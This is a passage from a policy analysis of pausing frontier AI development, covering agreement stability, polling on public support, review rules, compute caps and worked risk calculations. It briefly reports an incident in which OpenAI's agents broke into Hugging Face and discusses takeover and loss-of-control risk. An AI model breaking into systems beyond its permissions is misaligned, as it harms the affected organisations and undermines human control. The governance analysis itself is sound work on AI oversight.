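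Evidence about control should therefore count for at least as much as the estimate of how long the agreement can hold. If inspectors have shown that they can contain AI at one level and get useful research from it, instability is a reason to move to the next level sooner. Without that evidence, instability makes the move riskier.

### A shorter pause or stronger verification

An unstable agreement is a reason to end the pause early only if an orderly restart would be much safer than a collapse. Let *q* be the chance that the agreement collapses in the next month, and suppose development after a collapse would be *k* times as dangerous as development after an orderly restart. Another month reduces the remaining danger by the safety yield *m*, but it also adds a chance *q* of making that danger *k* times as large. Leaving aside other costs of waiting and any chance of collapse during the restart,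 the extra month is worthwhile if

*m* > *q* × (*k* − 1)

With *q* at 0.8 per cent and *k* at 5, research has to remove more than 3.2 per cent of the remaining danger each month. Gan's yield of 8.3 per cent a month is well above this threshold, but a yield of 10 per cent a year, or about 0.9 per cent a month, is below it. Stocks of chips and banned algorithms raise *k*, so an unstable agreement needs faster research to justify each further year.

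A firm end date also reduces the temptation to cheat. A secret programme that needs seven months to catch up cannot do so if its rival will restart in six. In Gan's example, affordable monitoring deters cheating until month 18.9, when catching up takes 6.89 months. If the pause is due to end by about month 25, a country that starts cheating after month 18.9 has too little time to overtake its rival, although it could still narrow the gap. This works only if both sides believe the date, because an expected extension would give the cheater more time.

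Stronger verification is the better remedy when countries mainly fear that others are cheating. If better inspections halved *q*, the required yield would fall from 3.2 to 1.6 per cent a month, and a pause that had looked too risky to extend might become worth extending. When catch-up time is short, faster detection and an agreed plan for restarting quickly also help. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in restarting shortens cooperation by about four months.

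Inspectors can do less about a growing stock of chips, but limiting chip production would slow that growth. If computing power stopped growing, the response window in Gan's model would not shrink. Limiting production would also leave less computing power for alignment research and for the AI services people use.

More inspections also won't save an agreement that a government wants to leave for other reasons. If one side thinks the terms are unfair, renegotiating them may help more than adding inspectors. If a government hostile to the deal is about to take office, there may be no time to renegotiate. The existing parties would then have to choose between restarting development in an orderly way while they still cooperate and risking a sudden restart later. Restarting early is the better choice only if the next system is already safe enough to develop under joint supervision. Otherwise, they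 could use the remaining months to destroy surplus chips and secure their most capable models, which would make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous.

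## Political willingness to keep pausing

Even if no country cheats, a pause can end because it loses political support at home. Voters may want the cures that more capable AI could bring, companies may lobby to resume development, or a new government may have other priorities.

Political willingness limits how long a pause can last, however much safety research is left to do. It also shows what people accept, which matters in itself in a democracy. The design of the pause affects that willingness, because people accept a wait more readily if they can see what it is achieving.

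Suppose support for a pause falls from 65 to 45 per cent in its third year. If voters understand the danger and would rather accept it than keep waiting, the government has a good reason to end the pause. If voters are angry because a few companies keep all the profits from human-level AI, sharing those profits might restore support. If support keeps falling whatever the government does, the government has to plan for an end date it didn't choose.

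Public support also has to reach policymakers. *The current bottleneck is political will* describes political will as a funnel of stages that each policymaker has to move through. Perhaps a third or more of the policymakers the author has met at international forums have not reached even the lowest stage. In the US Congress, 40 members, or about 7 per cent, have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or losing control of AI, up from a handful in early 2023. Discussing the danger is a much smaller step than voting for a pause.

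### What Americans tell pollsters

Most polls about AI measure concern rather than support for a pause. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. But people who think this may want development slowed without wanting it paused.

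In a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The clearest support for a pause comes from a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the group behind the 2023 open letter. Just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. The wording probably raised this figure, because it gave a reason to pause and mentioned no drawbacks. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people may not distinguish sharply between a pause and a slowdown.

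Other polls show growing unease. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs. The table includes another result from that poll, reported in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), a similar survey by Gallup and Bentley University, covered in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, and a February poll from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

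| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Main answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Speed of AI progress | 63% too quick | Concern |
| Quinnipiac, in Bloomberg | March 2026 | Good or harm in daily life | 55% more harm, up 11 points in a year | Concern |
| Gallup and Bentley, in Semafor | 2026 | Good or harm overall | Nearly 40% more harm, up from 31% | Concern |
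| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast | Concern |
| Rutgers | August 2026 | Strict regulation because of risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% strict, 25% minimal | Support for regulation |
| CBS News | September 2026 | Slowing or stopping development | Slow it but don't stop it | Support for a slowdown |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour | Support for a pause |

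Nearly the same share of respondents said AI was moving too fast in Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's September poll, although OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the two. The polls are hard to compare, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of three speeds. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who said "too fast" fell from 75 to 65 per cent. These results give no sign that the break-in caused a large rise in concern. They don't prove that concern fell either, since unsure people may say "about right" when they have no better option.

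In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, and 39 per cent of adults trust neither to handle AI well. A politician who supported a pause might therefore find many voters open to persuasion, though none of these polls shows how many would change their vote over it.

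### What the events of 2026 changed

The break-in seems to have affected experts and companies more than the general public. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that after the break-in he had cut from 30 to 20 per cent his estimate of the chance that the United States would simply race ahead, but had raised his estimate for Plan A only from 15 to 18 per cent. The remaining seven points must have gone to other courses, which include slowing down by a few months while staying ahead of China. An incident can create support for some action without creating much support for a long pause.

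The employees' open letter of late July also encouraged Kokotajlo, because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed its request. He said that until recently the companies' stated plan had been roughly to race.

In September, the leaders of several frontier companies called for a slowdown, which brought the question far more attention. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) warned that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

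President Trump resisted the idea because he feared it would give China an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders report. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). About two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). These statements can be reconciled, but a company or a foreign government could infer little from them about how long Trump would support a pause.

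Also in November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). A lawsuit can bring an incident back into the news for years as new documents and testimony come out, which may slow the decline in public attention.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. The charge could badly damage a pause that companies had asked for. Gallup (2026) found that only 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. That distrust makes people want rules, but also makes them suspicious of rules the leading companies like.

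Jurkovic, who wants aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months, expects little from the federal government after an incident of this size. He would lobby Congress and the White House for a pause only if something about ten times as severe happened within six months. Otherwise, he sees more hope in persuading the companies directly or getting California to act.

### Why support may fade or grow

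A pause may lose support because it works. If it prevents disasters, people see fewer reasons for it each year, while the delayed benefits stay just as attractive. Bostrom adds that if people conclude an early pause was pointless, they will be less willing to pause later. Ignored warnings can have a similar effect, because the people who gave them lose credibility if no catastrophe follows.

Katja Grace argues in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, a post on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, that doing something once makes it much easier to do again. A commenter on the LessWrong version doubted this, because opposition to Covid restrictions had grown after people lived through them. Another replied that lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, while most people would hardly notice a halt in AI research.

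The second commenter is probably right about a pause today, but people would notice more during a pause at human-level AI. Having seen AI do the work of top experts, they could imagine what the next system might do for a sick relative. Bostrom argues that old and ill people have the strongest personal interest in an early launch, while healthy and comfortable people have less to lose by waiting. Patients' groups might therefore campaign to resume development, and politicians would find them hard to ignore.

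AI companies would have money to lobby against the pause, because they could still sell human-level AI during it. Investors who paid for data centres in the hope of superintelligence would also want a return. Companies could use the AI to write persuasive articles against the pause faster than campaigners could answer them. However, a company with the best permitted model might prefer the pause to continue, because a competitor could otherwise release a more capable one.

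Job losses could instead strengthen support for a pause. In the Gallup and Bentley survey, nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and 6 per cent expected more jobs. The philosopher Toby Ord, in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), suggests that mass unemployment could make slowing AI a vote-winner. But people who have lost their jobs to existing AI may care more about income than about what the next model can do. If the pause brings them no money, they could come to see it as a way to protect the owners of existing AI.

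Support for a pause might also grow with time. Ord thinks a long moratorium could come to seem normal and discourage speculative investment, which would make it easier to maintain. If so, the pressure to resume may be greatest in the first few years, while investors still hope for a quick restart.

### Whether to pause early or late

People who want to pause immediately often argue that pausing will be harder once AI reaches human level. AI will be worth far more by then, and each company will have to choose between a certain loss if it stops and an uncertain catastrophe if it continues. Under that pressure, a company may persuade itself that the danger is small. If AI can do AI research, small groups may also be able to make progress in secret, so inspectors will have more to look for. Society may also have changed so much that plans made today no longer suit it.

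The usual argument against pausing early is that political will is scarce and people should save it for later. Davidson, a Forethought researcher, has normally thought in terms of having "limited chips to spend on pausing". He thinks a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have produced almost nothing useful. Amodei and Bostrom likewise expect researchers to learn more from stronger AI. Ord adds that leaders will find the danger easier to believe when they can see what existing systems do, instead of having to extrapolate.

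Grace rejects the idea that willingness to pause is in fixed supply. Grace argues that a major obstacle is people's belief that a pause is impossible, and that one successful pause would show them otherwise and leave behind mechanisms for the next one. Davidson accepts that a pause today might make a later one more likely, but thinks it could have the opposite effect if people saw no concrete benefit. One commenter on Grace's post put the odds at about 50–50.

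Whether an early pause helps depends partly on how much it reduces the chance of a later one. Suppose a pause today would remove 10 per cent of the later danger. A pause near human level would remove 60 per cent, but governments have only a 50 per cent chance of managing one. Waiting for the late pause then leaves 70 per cent of the danger on average. Pausing now as well leaves less, unless it cuts the chance of a late pause from 50 per cent to below 37 per cent. If the early pause used up all the political will, there would be no late pause and 90 per cent of the danger would remain. An early pause that taught researchers nothing would do harm if it reduced the chance of a late pause at all.

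Whether to pause early or late also depends on how fast AI progresses. Jurkovic thinks superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows development. In that case, even a late pause would have to begin soon, and the two sides differ by only months. Ord's median estimate for AI that could transform the world is 2038. If he is right, public patience with a five-year pause beginning in 2027 might run out long before AI reached human level.

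### When a pause becomes permanent

A pause may also fail to end when it should. In the 2023 debate, Barnett put the chance of a very long halt at 10 to 50 per cent. He meant legal restrictions, with no fixed end date, that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. Governments might ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might keep extending a temporary halt, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month suspension of some nuclear power became part of a complete phase-out. Or they might set rules too strict for anyone to meet; American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, although building new plants is legal.

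Barnett thought AI was especially exposed to this because developers might be unable for decades to prove that an AI wasn't hiding its intentions. Since training gets cheaper every year, he feared that governments could maintain a long ban only through something like a global police state. Critics replied that people would give up the pause rather than accept such a state.

Barnett's definition covers some pauses that go as planned. Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years and has no end date, so it almost qualifies even if it ends on time. By December 2026 no government had imposed restrictions of this kind on AI. But events in virus research now give Barnett's view more support than before. He had listed the 2014 gain-of-function moratorium among the moratoriums that governments soon lifted, and since then a new American suspension of the most dangerous work has become a lasting funding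 ban.

Bostrom explains how a pause could become permanent without anyone choosing that. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may think "not yet" at every moment and never go in. Governments could likewise accept the launch of superintelligence in principle but postpone it whenever the date arrives. Even consistent decision-makers could keep postponing it if each new group was healthy enough to gain from waiting.

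Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, because a company that pauses alone loses its lead and the pause then ends. The risk of endless delay is greater with a national moratorium, and greater still with a tightly enforced international one, since nobody anywhere could resume. The risk also depends on how the pause began. Bostrom thinks officials who halt AI for practical reasons are less likely to make the halt permanent than a mass movement that treats superintelligence as shameful. The strong inspections and public feeling that would sustain a long pause could therefore also stop it from ending.

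A commenter on Grace's post thinks the problem has no solution, because an agency created to prevent a technology gets blamed for accidents and has no incentive ever to allow the technology. Another commenter answered that people should weigh the risk of too much regulation against the risk of too little, because no government will get the amount exactly right.

Ord would accept the risk. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, while a moratorium ends only when society finds a compelling case for lifting it. He points out that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. He also thinks building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it.

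On this view, a ban that lasts because people keep choosing it is not a failure. But Ord's argument is weaker if people never get a real choice. Governments could guard against that by stating publicly, when the pause begins, what evidence would persuade them to let development resume. If researchers later provided that evidence and the pause continued without any new reason, the public would know that it was no longer needed.

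### When support will run out first

Suppose a government expects political support for a pause to last 12 months. In Gan's scenario, even all-out safety research takes at least 17 months to bring human-level AI within the hazard limit. If developers stopped that research after 12 months and went straight to human level, the hazard at that level would be about 3.4 times the limit.

A government could save the pause for the stage when research is most productive, but only if it prepares in advance. On LessWrong, one commenter expected an international pause to need years of persuasion, drafting and negotiation, and then perhaps two years' notice. Another thought the US government could largely pause domestic development by ordering the largest laboratories to stop and settling the details later. That commenter took the government's recent restrictions on new AI models as a sign that it could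 act quickly. Both could be right, since a domestic order doesn't require China's agreement. Governments that want to pause late should therefore work out now how to track chips and inspect data centres. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese companies were level, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle.

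Legislators can also use temporary support to pass rules that will outlast it. They could require inspections and protect whistleblowers while an incident is still in the news, and those laws would remain in force after the pause ended. Kokotajlo now regrets that the Plan A scenario has so little serious domestic regulation before the deal with China. He thinks such rules would be easier to pass than a treaty and would make a treaty more likely. Ord would start with a norm against training AI to reason in ways that people can't read, because norms become harder to break the longer they last. But laws written in a hurry can be bad. Bostrom warns of "safety theater" that adds paperwork without reducing the danger, so it would help to have drafts ready before the next incident.

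If support is still going to run out, the government should plan how development will resume. In the 12-month example, it could first let developers advance to a level below human level, where their existing safety knowledge is enough to meet the limit. They would continue safety research at that level and advance further only when the research allowed it. This would give the public some of the benefits it was impatient for. The government would also need to cap computing power to keep companies from stockpiling chips for the restart. It should put these terms into law while it still has the votes to extend the pause, because companies have little reason to accept conditions on a restart they expect to get anyway.

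## Running the reviews: who decides, by what default, with a worked example

The people who run a pause need rules for acting on the evidence it produces. They have to set a minimum wait and decide what to measure, when to meet, and what happens if they can't agree. They also have to decide how development would resume and how they could stop it again. These rules are easier to agree on at the start, when nobody knows whose side the evidence will favour.

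Past treaties offer little to copy. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines eight arms control and environmental agreements and finds that none states what its members must achieve before it ends. The agreements mostly cover early withdrawal by a member country.

### A minimum length

A minimum length allows time to collect evidence before the first review. One test of a safety method can show how good the method is, but measuring how fast it is improving takes at least two tests, some months apart. A minimum also spares governments a campaign to resume in the first month. The drawback is that they can't resume early if research goes unexpectedly well.

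Finke would start with a five-year minimum, to give a new organisation time to propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. But on Lifland's estimate, the agreement would then have a 35 to 40 per cent chance of failing before the first review, compared with about 9 per cent under a one-year minimum.

The first review will show whether the minimum was about right. It was too short if researchers can present only plans and half-finished experiments, and too long if they had clear results many months earlier but nobody could act on them.

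### Indicators and thresholds

When the pause begins, governments should publish what they will measure and what result would be good enough. Otherwise each side can wait for the results and then pick the measure that suits it.

Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing the limits by their accuracy and verifiability. A condition is accurate if meeting it means that people have really dealt with the risk, and verifiable if everyone can see that the members have met it.

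| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| A set time has passed | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety research and in preparing society | High | Medium |

The most accurate condition is also the hardest to check. Finke would still put accuracy first, assuming governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

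One of Finke's examples shows how a precise threshold can mislead. Testers who were offered good rewards spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A threshold should therefore state who does the testing and for how long.

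People may also tamper with the evidence. Companies will work hard to meet whatever condition governments set, whether or not that makes AI safer. Someone who wants the pause to continue could cause incidents on purpose. To make capability scores harder to game, Lifland and colleagues would keep some tests private and use a broad measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. That index combines many tests into one scale.

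Thresholds can be too strict as well as too loose. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns against very high absolute standards, such as a formal proof that further development is safe. Like Binder, Carlsmith would weigh what another year of research achieves against the background risk. On Carlsmith's rough figures, another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Research could easily achieve that at first, but perhaps not once the remaining risk is small.

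Reviewers may think it reckless to resume even when every indicator has met its threshold. They should be free to overrule the thresholds if they publish their reasons. If they overrule the thresholds at every review, the indicators don't measure something relevant to the decision and need replacing.

### Review dates

Fixed review dates keep a pause from continuing only because nobody asks whether it should. They also stop companies from calling for a review whenever the latest results look good. But everyone can prepare for a fixed date, and Finke expects lobbying to concentrate around an agreement's renewal date.

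The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty with a review conference every three years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would halt AI well below human level. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the treaty as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later.

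Three years is a long gap in this field, and MIRI concedes it may need to be shorter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the proposal, say the number of operations needed to train a model of given ability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, after three years the largest legal training run could match one that would have needed 27 times as many operations at the start. The treaty also bans the research behind this trend, but some progress would probably continue anyway.

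MIRI's proposed treaty would therefore let technical limits change between conferences. Its technical body would test newly trained models to see whether the limits were still low enough. If the limits were too high and waiting was dangerous, the body's director could lower them immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

For a pause at human-level AI, where AI systems could do much of the research, yearly reviews seem a better fit. The reviews are too far apart if governments keep calling emergency meetings between them, and too close together if two in a row consider the same data.

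### When the reviewers disagree

Under MIRI's treaty, an Executive Council makes the main decisions, and its first members are the United States and China. Any change needs the consent of every member, and without it the existing rules stay in force. The treaty has no end date, so if one country wants to resume and the other doesn't, the halt continues.

This default suits a decision where one mistake is much easier to correct than the other. Reviewers who wait a year too long can resume the year after, but if they resume too soon and people lose control of AI, no later review can help. But a veto also lets a country prolong the pause for reasons unrelated to safety, such as gaining time to catch up, and either country can block a lasting cut in the limits. If algorithms keep improving, an unchanged limit permits more capable AI every year, so deadlock would gradually weaken the halt.

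Finke prefers the opposite default. Members would have five years to agree on the conditions for relaxing the limits. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Governments may be more willing to sign if they know the agreement won't bind them indefinitely, but they are most likely to disagree when the evidence is ambiguous, which is a bad time for a pause to lapse.

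If the pause might lapse, each country also has to guess what the other will do. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the risk of extinction is 10 per cent if neither country rushes to superintelligence, 50 per cent if your country builds it first, and 60 per cent if the rival does. If you expect the rival to wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so you will probably wait too. If you expect the rival to rush, you have a reason to build it first. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, and a renewal date on which the pause might end could shift both countries from expecting the other to wait to expecting it to rush.

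Governments could choose something in between. After a deadlock, the pause might continue for six months while outside experts examined the disputed evidence, and then end unless most members voted to keep it. Finke also suggests naming a smaller group of members whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase.

When the default is a veto, the warning sign is a country that blocks every proposal and won't say what evidence would change its mind. A jump in chip orders before each renewal date is the warning sign for a renewable term, because it means companies are betting that the pause will end.

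A country that loses the argument may want to leave. Both proposals allow this only after extraordinary events, but they require different amounts of notice. Finke chose four months' notice because the fastest recent construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. If an outsider started building one, members would have time to respond. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would not allow withdrawal at all.

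MIRI's proposal requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that time, the country must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and afterwards other countries could still attack its data centres if it tried to develop superintelligence. These terms strongly discourage leaving, but they may also lead a government determined to build AI to cheat in secret, since leaving openly would mean losing the chips it needs.

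### Who approves the next step

Carlsmith thinks a series of approvals is a better model than a single pause that ends once researchers have solved alignment. Before each new level of capability, developers would have to show that they could reach it safely. The standards might change between levels. For instance, reviewers might have to accept less certainty if secret projects were catching up.

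A regulator could run this system within one country. A company would submit a safety case, and the regulator's staff would examine it without passing the company's secrets to competitors. Carlsmith compares this to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft but doesn't build them.

Rival countries have no equally neutral judge. An international team assessing an American safety case might need to know how the model works, and the United States would assume that anything the team's Chinese members saw would reach Beijing. A secret Chinese project could then use that information, which would shorten the time a pause could safely last. The countries could avoid the problem by sharing everything, but the leading country would lose its advantage. They could also rule out further approvals, but then the pause would have no orderly end. Carlsmith hopes AI might help check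 safety cases without exposing their contents, but doesn't offer a full solution.

MIRI's treaty has no neutral judge. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and give written approval before any medium-sized training run. This arrangement is probably easier for MIRI than it would be for Plan A, because runs that stay far below the frontier contain fewer valuable secrets.

Carlsmith's main worry about restraining AI is that whoever approves its development could become dangerously powerful. An official who can only say yes or no has less power than one who also runs the AI, but the two roles are hard to separate at the international level. If governments merged all development into one project, the people who decided what it could build might also control the most capable AI. The same could happen if one country enforced the limits through overwhelming military strength.

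Others share the concern without rejecting central control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists the concentration and abuse of power among the risks of centralising development, but tentatively favours an international project over the other feasible options. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse. They expect that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence.

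That is a good reason to have an approving body, but it doesn't settle how to restrain that body. Carlsmith suggests dividing its powers among several independent institutions, making it work in public, and adding sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless legislators renew it. A sunset clause on the pause itself would bring back the danger of an accidental lapse. Governments could avoid this by setting end dates for the officials' terms but not for the ban. Under MIRI's treaty, the director of the technical body serves a four-year term, renewable once.

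Reviewers should watch the balance of power throughout a pause because, as Carlsmith points out, it can easily get worse with time, while safety knowledge rarely does. If the approving body starts exempting its own projects, or accepts one country's applications far more often than another's and can't explain why, it is contributing to the imbalance.

### Small steps and the power to stop again

Finke would relax the agreement by raising the limit on training runs in stages. After each stage, researchers could compare the new models with their predictions before anyone built stronger ones. The drawbacks are that each step needs another difficult decision and that people live with dangerous AI for longer while the limit rises.

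A seemingly small increase in the limit on computing power can also have a large effect. Suppose governments double the limit after a year in which algorithms became three times as efficient. Developers can then do the equivalent of six times as much training as before. Reviewers therefore need to test what the new models can do as well as measure the computing power used to train them. If a model is much more capable than anyone predicted, the next increase should wait.

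After development resumes, governments still need a way to stop it. MIRI's technical body could halt any monitored training run that showed worrying abilities or behaviour until it was satisfied that the run could safely continue. This power depends on inspectors, chip records and laws that companies may want to abolish once the pause is over. Governments could practise by ordering a company to stop a harmless training run. If the order takes three weeks to take effect and companies can train a new model in two, they could finish a dangerous model before governments could stop them.

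### Compute reallocation: a setting between stop and go

Reviewers can set a pace between a halt and full speed by limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, and raising or lowering that limit at each review. Larsen and Dean call this compute reallocation. In their illustration, capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's computing power, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and safety and other research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4 to 11 per cent.

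They expect a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 to delay an intelligence explosion (the rapid acceleration of AI research) by a year, but they think the cap is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up something more lasting, such as Plan A or Plan S.

Limits on computing power may delay the most advanced AI abilities longest. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives an illustrative forecast in which slower growth in computing power delays AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month from 2029 to 2033. The delays are generally longer for harder tasks and higher standards of reliability.

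The cap works only if outsiders can check it. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish their shares every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research. They doubt that the basic version would withstand determined cheating, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total computing power, a company that reported a share of 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent. In a full pause, where the permitted share is zero, an error of that size could hide a substantial project.

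Other rules depend on the same records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that a company could use unmonitored chips to break almost any limit on AI research, including limits that don't mention computing power, such as a delay before using a new model for research.

It also matters where the computing power comes from. Gan considers taking it only from customers, mostly early on, and giving it to safety research, while capability research continues on its usual schedule. This lowers a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe from full-speed development to 51 per cent, and a 25 per cent risk to 14 per cent. Both results are within a percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research, given the same limit on how much service customers may lose. Reviewers who can't agree to slow development might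 therefore still do a lot of good by agreeing to give safety research more computing power. But this would give governments and workers no extra time to adjust.

A cap can also come with other measures. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes combining a hard cap on research computing with a tax that rises as companies approach it. The cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as loss of control, and the tax is for dangers that grow gradually with capability. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would set thresholds for automated AI research in advance and shift resources only after a company crossed one. Companies would give up nothing unless the danger arose, but the tests would have to detect it in time.

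Reallocation also makes disagreement easier to handle, because two governments that can't agree whether to resume may be able to settle on 5 per cent instead of 15. If capabilities keep rising as fast as before after the reported share has fallen, either companies are mislabelling their research or better algorithms are making up for the lost computing power. In either case, a lower cap alone may not help.

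### A worked example

The example below shows how yearly reviews could combine the evidence. The numbers are invented, except the chance of collapse, which follows Lifland's estimate.

- Resuming development now carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe.
- Each year of safety research removes a quarter of that risk.
- Each year of waiting adds 1 percentage point of risk from existing AI and other dangers.
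- The agreement has a 9 per cent chance of collapsing each year. If it does, development resumes in a race with a 40 per cent risk.

At each review, governments compare what another year would gain with what it would add. The gain is the fall in the risk of resuming. Against it they set the 1 point from waiting and the chance of a collapse. A collapse means facing a risk of 40 per cent instead of the lower one that an orderly restart would have carried a year later. Another year is therefore worthwhile if the gain is greater than

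1 + 0.09 × (40 − next year's risk)

| Review | Risk if they resume now | Risk a year later | Gain from waiting | Risk added by waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 15 | 5 | 3.25 | Wait |
| After one year | 15 | 11.25 | 3.75 | 3.59 | Wait |
| After two years | 11.25 | 8.44 | 2.81 | 3.84 | Resume |

The pause ends after two years, when the risk of resuming is 11.25 per cent.

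That figure overstates how much the pause achieves, because it leaves out the risks of waiting and of the agreement collapsing. With those included, a plan to pause for two years has an overall risk of 18.1 per cent, less than 2 percentage points lower than with no pause. The agreement's fragility cancels most of the benefit of the research.

The second decision is very close, with 3.75 points on one side and 3.59 on the other, and no reviewer could estimate the risks that precisely. A mistake here does little harm, since the overall risk is 18.3 per cent with a one-year pause and 19.0 per cent with a three-year pause. The outcome will probably depend on the rule for what happens when reviewers disagree.

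### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one number and leaves the others as they were. The last column includes the risk of waiting and of collapse.

| Change | Length of pause | Risk when they resume | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 11.25% | 18.1% |
| Research removes half of the risk each year | 2 years | 5% | 12.9% |
| The yearly chance of collapse is 3% | 4 years | 6.3% | 14.0% |
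| Delay has a further cost worth 1 point a year | 1 year | 15% | 18.3% |
| Research removes a tenth of the risk each year | No pause | 20% | 20% |

If research halves the risk each year, the pause is much more useful but should not last any longer. After two years only 5 points of risk are left, so a third year could remove just 2.5 points. It would also add more than 4 points, mainly because a collapse would then wipe out so much progress.

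A more stable agreement justifies a much longer pause. With a 3 per cent chance of collapse, the second year adds less than 2 points of risk instead of 3.6, so the smaller gains of the third and fourth years are still worth having. In this example, inspectors who made the agreement that stable would lower the overall risk by about 4 points.

The extra harm from delay could represent lost medical treatments, if governments judged a year without them to be as bad as another point of risk. The first year's benefit still outweighs this harm, but the second year's was so small that any substantial extra harm would cancel it.

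When research removes only a tenth of the risk, the first year of a pause removes 2 percentage points of risk and adds almost 3. But resuming still carries a 20 per cent risk, and governments would do better to look for faster research or a stronger agreement than to accept that.

Governments would not know in advance how fast research would reduce the risk. Suppose research is equally likely to remove half of the risk each year or a tenth of it, and the first year shows which. The best fixed length is one year, with an average overall risk of 17.3 per cent. If governments decide after the first year, they can extend the pause for a second year when research is fast and resume development when it is slow, which lowers the average to 17.0 per cent. The improvement is small because a fragile agreement gives governments little room to act on what they learn.

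### Looking more than a year ahead

In the original example, governments need to look only one year ahead. Each extra year of the pause removes less risk than the one before, because less is left for research to remove. It also adds more risk, because a collapse of the pause would waste more progress. Once a year fails the test, every later year fails by a wider margin, so extending the pause further could not make up for it.

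The length of the pause also depends on how dangerous a collapse would be. If the risk after a collapse were 28 per cent instead of 40, the pause would last three years; at 42 per cent it would last one year, and at 60 per cent it wouldn't start. Preparations that lower this risk, such as limiting stockpiles of chips, can therefore justify a longer pause even if they do nothing to prevent a collapse.

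Fixing the risk after a collapse at 40 per cent also assumes that safety research would then be of no use. If developers could still apply what they had learned, that risk would fall as research progressed. If it were always twice the risk of an orderly restart, for example, the pause would last five years, until the risk of resuming was below 5 per cent. Governments that publish safety methods and train developers to use them would therefore have a reason to wait longer.

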